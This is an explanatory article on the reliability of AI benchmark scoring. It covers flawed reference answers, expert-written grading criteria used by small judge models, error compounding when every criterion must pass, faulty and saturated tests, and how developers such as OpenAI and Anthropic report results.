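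Reference answers can also be wrong, as in Omni-MATH. When Artificial Analysis revised AA-LCR, a test of 100 questions about long documents, it corrected 16 of the reference answers. If all 16 had been plainly wrong, a model that answered every question correctly could have scored only 84%.

The choice of questions can also put particular models at a disadvantage. Humanity's Last Exam tested candidate questions on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1 and a few other models, and used the results to select hard ones. Those models' low scores therefore partly reflect the selection. Artificial Analysis discourages comparing those models directly with models that weren't used to select the questions.

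### Criteria that let a small judge grade a stronger model

Code can pass every test and still be a burden to the people who maintain it. The coding company Cognition built FrontierCode to measure whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's change. For the first version, more than 20 maintainers of open-source software wrote 150 tasks and the criteria for judging them (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*).

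Each submission goes through several checks. Hidden tests check whether the new code works, and other commands check whether it breaks anything or violates the project's formatting rules. The model's own tests must fail on the unfixed code, because a test that passes there doesn't detect the problem. Another check limits which files the model may change and by how much. A language model then reads the change and decides which of the maintainers' code quality criteria it meets. A submission that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

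One task was to add a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program printed the right output, but if someone later changed where the function sends warnings, the lines of a single message would end up in different places. The maintainer had foreseen this and made proper use of the function a blocking criterion.

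A judge asked just to compare two such changes might easily miss the difference, since both programs behave identically. With the maintainer's criterion, the judge only has to check how the code prints long warnings, so Artificial Analysis can use GPT-6 Luna, a small model, to grade changes written by much stronger ones. Its methodology gives no figure for how often Luna agrees with the maintainers, so the evidence that this works comes mostly from other benchmarks. On BusinessCaseBench and GIM, small judges with expert-written criteria ranked stronger contestants in largely the same order.

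HealthBench applies the same idea to medical advice. Each of its 5,000 health conversations has a list of criteria written by physicians. A criterion might be that the reply tells the user to call an ambulance. Some criteria carry negative points for harmful or misleading content. The judge checks the criteria one at a time, and the score is the net points divided by the maximum possible. For example, if a reply could earn 10, 6 and 4 points, and it meets the first two criteria but triggers a penalty of 5, it scores 11 out of 20, or 55%.

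Long replies have more chances to meet a criterion, so the headline score falls by 2.99 percentage points for every 500 characters above 2,000 and rises by the same amount for every 500 below. At 3,000 characters, the reply in the example would drop from 55% to about 49%. The judge is still GPT-4.1, to match OpenAI's original setup. This keeps new scores comparable with old ones. The physicians' criteria should make the judge's age matter less than it would on AlpacaEval.

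### When every criterion has to pass

GDP.pdf, a set of 100 tasks about long professional documents, gives credit only if an answer meets every criterion. This makes the test harder but also magnifies the effect of the judge's mistakes. Each task has about 13 criteria. If the judge wrongly fails 1% of the criteria that an answer meets, and these mistakes are independent, a flawless answer passes 88% of the time. If it wrongly fails 3%, a flawless answer passes only 67% of the time. Errors like these narrow the score gaps between strong models.

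The problem grows with the number of criteria. Harvey LAB-AA, a separate legal benchmark developed with the legal AI company Harvey, has a median of 55 criteria per task. A judge with a 1% error rate would pass a flawless answer on all 55 only 58% of the time. The benchmark uses three judges, but its headline score is the average share of judges who passed every criterion, so a flawless answer would still score 58% on average. A majority vote on each criterion would raise this to about 98% if the judges' mistakes were independent.

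Real error rates may be much lower, and errors affect scores that give partial credit less. GDP.pdf and Harvey LAB-AA both report the share of individual criteria met as a second measure. If two models are far apart on the main score but close on this one, most of the gap comes from a few missed or misjudged criteria.

### What the criteria leave out

A judge with a checklist can't give credit for a quality that nobody listed. In November, OpenAI said that its cheaper model GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a point of GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, although Astra is about five points ahead on the Index as a whole. Astra's code may be better in ways the maintainers hadn't thought to reward, which the scores wouldn't show. The two models may also be equally good at this kind of coding, and with 132 tasks the near-tie could be partly luck.

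Cognition tries to find such gaps before a task goes into use. The maintainer has to write four solutions of different quality, with scores meant to range from 0% to 100%, to show that the criteria can tell them apart. This tests the grading directly, but only up to the quality of the best solution the maintainer can write, and a model that does even better still can't score above 100%.

Tests can also reject a correct solution that their writers didn't expect. Maintainers therefore write a valid solution that differs from the official one and check that it passes. Cognition also built a tool in which a language model adapts the tests to the submission, for instance when a function has a different name. The adapted tests then determine whether the code works. This accepts more correct solutions, but grading again depends partly on a model, which could loosen a test so much that a faulty solution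 passes.

Judges also miss errors when they don't have the contestant's sources. On GDP.pdf, the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, receives the task, the answer and one criterion, but not the document. An answer that meets every criterion gets full marks even if it also invents a figure that no criterion mentions. In AA-Briefcase, judges applying the criteria are told to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, but not whether the source supports the claim, so a precise citation of a page that says something else can pass.

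Harvey LAB-AA added a check for invented content after lawyers in Harvey's own studies named such content as a main reason for preferring one thorough answer over another. One judge compares the submission with the case documents and lists possible false statements, and a second reviews each item. A single serious invention reduces the task's score to zero. The check depends much more on the judge's ability than a yes-or-no criterion does, because nobody tells the judge what to look for. Artificial Analysis uses GPT-6 Sol at high effort for it. The check uses only the case documents, so it doesn't cover invented court rulings.

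Some qualities are very hard to put into criteria. None of the nine benchmarks in the Index tests creative writing, everyday conversation or personal advice. For visual design, Artificial Analysis runs separate leaderboards that still rely on preference. Human graders rate the interactive 3D scenes in AA-3D. In Code2Video-AA, Gemini 4 Argon compares short videos that models have written as code, and it is also one of the models being ranked.

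### Faulty and exhausted tests

SWE-bench Verified, which scores fixes to real software by running tests, shows that removing the judge doesn't remove marking errors. In February 2026 OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). Many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. According to Lu and colleagues, a test in benchmarks of this type may require an exact error message or function name that the task never mentioned, or it may cover too few cases and let a wrong solution through.

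Like a judge's errors, faulty tests can change the ranking if they affect some models more than others, for instance if better models more often find unusual solutions that the tests wrongly reject. The ranking can also change if some models were trained on the problems, because this raises only those models' scores.

Keeping the tasks secret makes exposure less likely. Cognition doesn't publish FrontierCode's tasks, and Artificial Analysis removed the 600 published questions from its AA-Omniscience test. But outsiders can't check secret tasks for faulty tests the way OpenAI checked SWE-bench Verified.

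Even a sound test stops distinguishing the top models once they all pass it. CritPt v2 has 70 research-level physics problems, and a program checks the answers, which are numbers, formulas or short pieces of code. When it launched, seven frontier models solved 30 of the problems in all five of their attempts. Artificial Analysis therefore uses only the other 40 in the Index.

Dropping the easy problems widens the score gaps between the leading models without adding information about them. Suppose two models both solve the 30 easy problems, and one solves 20 of the other 40 while the second solves 24. On the full set they score 71% and 77%, and on the hard subset 50% and 60%. The lead grows from 6 points to 10, but it is still a lead of four problems and is no more certain than before. Separating the two models more reliably would take new hard problems. The 30 easy ones may still be useful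 for comparing weaker models.

Requiring repeated success is another way to spread out scores that are close to the maximum. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on single attempts. On a stricter score that requires consistent success across four related questions, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Consistency matters to users because they still have to check the answers of a model that is only usually right. But because the questions are easy, the stricter score can't show which model does better on hard ones.

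### The cost of expert standards

Maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each FrontierCode task, so the first version took at least 6,000 hours of expert work. Humanity's Last Exam had nearly 1,000 contributors competing for $500,000 in prizes, according to Epoch AI, or about $200 for each of its 2,500 questions. An AI-judged benchmark such as Arena-Hard costs far less to set up, because its prompts come from existing conversations.

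Expert work becomes cheaper per model as more models take the test, but only while the test remains useful. The Index replaced its version of Terminal-Bench twice between June and October 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a security test. When models score this high, experts have to write harder problems that the best models can't yet solve, and they need to know the answers or be able to check them.

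### What developers now report

OpenAI's recent announcements feature tests and expert-written criteria much more than general AI-judged preference. The benchmarks OpenAI puts first for GPT-6 Astra are Terminal-Bench-Science, ARC-AGI-3, FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench 4.0 and AutomationBench, all of which a program can score. For the later GPT-6.2 models, Newsroom America lists results on FrontierCode 2.0 and Harvey LAB-AA, where language models apply expert criteria, and on several science and office-work tests. Neither set of featured results includes AlpacaEval, MT-Bench or Arena-Hard.

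When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, it mainly pointed to work the models had completed, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, large software migrations and solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, also reports record scores on various outside benchmarks. Finished projects can show that a model has reached a new level, but they can't be used to rank it against competitors, because none attempted the same work under the same conditions.

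The older AI-judged benchmarks now appear mainly in research papers. Researchers used them in 2025 to compare training methods, as in *RLBFF* and *DRIFT*, and in 2026 to study the judges themselves, as Yorke and Ayyagari did. Developers may not have entirely stopped reporting results on them, though, since the Arena-Hard scores that LLM Stats collects come from developers.

Developers' own comparisons need care even when the scoring is objective. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work. It also noted that Fable's leaderboard results left out nine tasks on which a fallback model was used. Omitting them could raise or lower Fable's score, depending on how hard they were.

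Independent testing largely supports the strong results that both companies claim. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on Terminal-Bench-Science and second to Claude Fable 5.2 on CritPt's hard subset, HLE-Diamond and AA-Omniscience accuracy. Programs score Terminal-Bench-Science and CritPt, and a model checks responses against reference answers on the other two, so none of the four results depends on which answer a judge prefers. GDPval-AA's top 15 in late November looked very different, but its operators may not have entered GPT-6.2 Astra by then.
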